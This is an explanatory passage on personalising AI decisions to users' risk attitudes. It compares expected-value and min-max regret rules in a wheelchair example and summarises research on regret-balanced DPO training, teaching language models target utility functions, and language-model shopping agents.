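Even a designer who has settled the moral question may not know the user's type. Suppose a wheelchair can save one minute by pushing through a corridor, with a 50% risk of collision. The rider may be like Ann, who considers a collision as bad as a delay of 3.97 minutes, or like Ben, who considers it as bad as a delay of 1 minute. With true probabilities, pushing through is worth 1 − 0.5 × 3.97 = −0.98 minutes to a rider like Ann and 1 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.50 minutes to a rider like Ben. Waiting is worth zero to both.

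If the posterior probability that the rider is like Ben is 0.7, pushing through has an expected value of

0.7 × 0.50 − 0.3 × 0.98 = +0.06 minutes

so a system that maximizes expected value pushes through. A system that minimizes the largest possible regret does the opposite.

| Action | Regret if the rider is like Ann | Regret if the rider is like Ben | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push through | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
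| Wait | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Pushing through has the higher expected value whenever the probability of Ben's type is above 0.66, so an error of five percentage points in the posterior would change the decision. This calls for caution, because posteriors tend to be overconfident when the learner treats its class parameters as known. But minimizing the largest regret doesn't use the posterior at all, so the rider would still have to wait if the probability of Ben's type were 0.99. A reasonable compromise is to drop types with very low posterior probability and apply the regret rule to the rest, although the designer then has to choose the cutoff.

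The learner can compare the two regrets because both are in minutes. If it had expressed them on each type's own reward scale, the type with the larger numbers would have dominated the comparison.

The moral question of whether to count or correct a rider's probability weights also affects how much the type matters. In this corridor it makes little difference, because counting Ben's weights raises his value for pushing through only from 0.50 to 0.55. Suppose instead that the risk is 1% and pushing through saves 0.02 minutes. With true probabilities, pushing through is worth −0.02 to Ann and +0.01 to Ben. With Ben's own weights, it is worth −0.02 to him as well. A system that counts the weights can therefore make both riders wait without knowing their types, but one that corrects the weights needs to know the type even though the two riders behave identically at this risk level.

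#### Asking another question

The wheelchair can also ask the rider a question before it acts. If the answer revealed the rider's type with certainty, the wheelchair would push through only for a rider like Ben, for an expected value of 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.35 minutes. That is 0.29 minutes better than acting on the current posterior.

Real questions reveal less. Suppose the question is the choice between the 5% ticket and $10, which 87% of prospect-theory users and 33% of expected-utility users answer by taking the ticket. If the rider takes it, the probability of Ben's type rises to 0.86 and the wheelchair pushes through. If the rider declines, it falls to 0.31 and the wheelchair waits. The expected value is then

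0.7 × 0.87 × 0.50 − 0.3 × 0.33 × 0.98 = 0.21 minutes

which is about 9 seconds better than not asking. Participants in the BROAD experiment took 28 seconds per answer, so the question isn't worth asking for one corridor. It pays for itself if the rider will meet at least four corridors like this one. This assumes that a money gamble reveals how the rider treats collisions. A question about the corridor itself would avoid that assumption and might settle the matter at once.

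This calculation gives a different rule for when to stop asking questions than the one used for classifying people. Another question doesn't help if every likely answer would lead to the same action, even if the person's type is still in doubt. Gao and colleagues similarly propose evaluating welfare adaptively, as answers arrive. They also report that estimates that borrow information from other people remain reliable with far fewer choices per person.

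### One policy for several types

A chatbot that serves strangers often can't ask or wait. Chidambaram and colleagues designed a method for this situation, which combines the language models from EM-DPO into a single model. The regret of group k under a policy q is

R(k) = average reward under group k's own best policy − average reward under q

with both averages computed using group k's reward function. The aim is a policy that makes the largest R(k) as small as possible without moving too far from the original language model. The practical version of the algorithm has four steps:

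1. Start with the original language model and give every group the same weight w(k).
2. Train on a few batches of comparisons with DPO, counting person i's comparisons by Σ w(k) · τ(i,k), where τ(i,k) is the person's posterior probability of belonging to group k.
3. Compute each group's regret.
4. Set each w(k) in proportion to exp(η · R(k)), where η controls how strongly the weights respond, and return to step 2.

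This method gives a group that is doing badly more influence over the next round of training. The table compares each group's regret on the simulated polling and personality data under this method, one model for everyone, and an equal mix of the group models.

| Group | Polling, min-max regret | Polling, one model | Polling, equal mix | Personality, min-max regret | Personality, one model | Personality, equal mix |
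|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.78 | 2.84 | 0 | 0 | 5.98 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 2.61 | 3.44 | 4.14 | 6.26 |
| Third | 1.73 | 3.18 | 3.54 | 0 | 0 | 4.44 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.74 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Worst | 1.73 | 3.18 | 3.54 | 3.44 | 4.14 | 6.26 |

Compared with a single model, the method reduced the worst regret by 46% on the polling data and 17% on the personality data. On the personality data, it also raised one group's regret from 1.46 to 1.74. Mixing the group models equally was the worst option on both data sets, so finding the groups doesn't help if the system then simply averages over them.

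These regrets are measured in implied reward, so they partly reflect how confident the group models are, as EM-DPO's reward margins do. The method also treats each group's model as the standard for what that group wants. On the personality data, EM-DPO's models for the two opposite groups predicted at most 58% of choices correctly, so a small regret against them is weak evidence that users lose little.

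Min-max regret differs from the rule in MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off group. Suppose policy A gives two groups rewards of 1 and 10, while policy B gives them 2 and 5. Maximizing the lowest reward selects B. Minimizing the largest regret selects A, because the first group gets only 1 less under A than under B, while the second group gets 5 less under B than under A. The regret rule is less likely to give up much of the other groups' reward for a group that gets a low reward under every policy.

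The groups in these experiments differ only in their rewards. To use the method for risk types, a developer would have to compute each type's regret from that type's own V, in a common unit, and decide whether a prospect-theory user's V includes the decision weights. Otherwise, a type with extreme weights could dominate training just because its model overweights rare losses.

### Giving a language model a user's attitude to risk

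After the designer chooses a target for a user, the system has to learn to act on it. Wang, Li and Chen (2025) tested this in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* on six open language models of seven or eight billion parameters. They chose a utility function, used it to generate noisy choices between lotteries, and tried to make the models choose the same way.

Putting examples of these choices in the prompt didn't improve accuracy, even with 40 examples. Telling the models to be aggressive or cautious gave only rough control over their scores on a standard risk questionnaire. Training was much more precise. The researchers compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to output the target's choice. The table gives the range of accuracy across the six models for three of the six targets. The "ceiling" is the target function's own accuracy, which is below 100% because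 its choices are noisy.

| Target | Fine-tuning | DPO | Ceiling | DPO, four options | Ceiling, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility (risk averse) | 78–86% | 85–92% | 94% | 73–79% | 86% |
| Power utility (risk seeking) | 75–94% | 94–98% | 99.9% | 79–86% | 99.6% |
| "Prospect theory" | 77–87% | 85–93% | 95% | 71–79% | 84% |

DPO beat fine-tuning in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target. The models trained only on pairs of lotteries, so their accuracy with four options shows that they learned something more general than pairwise comparison, though some fell well short of the ceiling.

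The prospect-theory target uses Tversky and Kahneman's exponents, their λ of 2.25 and a reference point of 500, but it omits the theory's probability weighting and values each option using the true probabilities. A model trained on it would be loss averse without overweighting rare events. This is one possible compromise for Paul, since it counts his loss aversion and corrects his probability weighting. A designer who wants to copy Paul would have to add the weighting function to the target, which Wang and colleagues didn't test. They also used textbook parameter values for their targets, so the results show that a model can learn a given attitude to risk but not that it can match a real user's.

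The training carried over poorly to non-financial risks. On a questionnaire about five areas of life, models trained toward different power-utility targets differed clearly in how willing they were to take financial risks, but much less on health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. A designer who wants an agent to handle medical risks the way its user does should therefore include medical choices in the training data.

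An agent that shops or invests for a user faces further problems. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews research on language models that choose for people. The models differ in their own risk aversion and loss aversion, so a user who switches models could get different decisions from the same instructions. They are also easier to nudge than people are, so a seller might influence a purchase through the agent even if the user would have resisted. Describing the user in the prompt helps with simple tasks, but models follow such descriptions inconsistently, especially when the preferences are uncommon. If most people distort probabilities, preferences like Ann's are uncommon, and an agent may serve her badly.

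Early evidence also suggests that agents' choices vary less than people's, and that updating a model can shift the market shares of the products it buys. A developer who has inferred different risk types should therefore check after each update that the agents still choose differently for people of different types.

Reusens and colleagues find no consensus on who is to blame when an agent decides badly and argue that users should give informed consent and understand how far they remain responsible. To give informed consent, Paul would have to know whether the agent uses his own weights or the true probabilities, because that determines whether it buys the 5% ticket.
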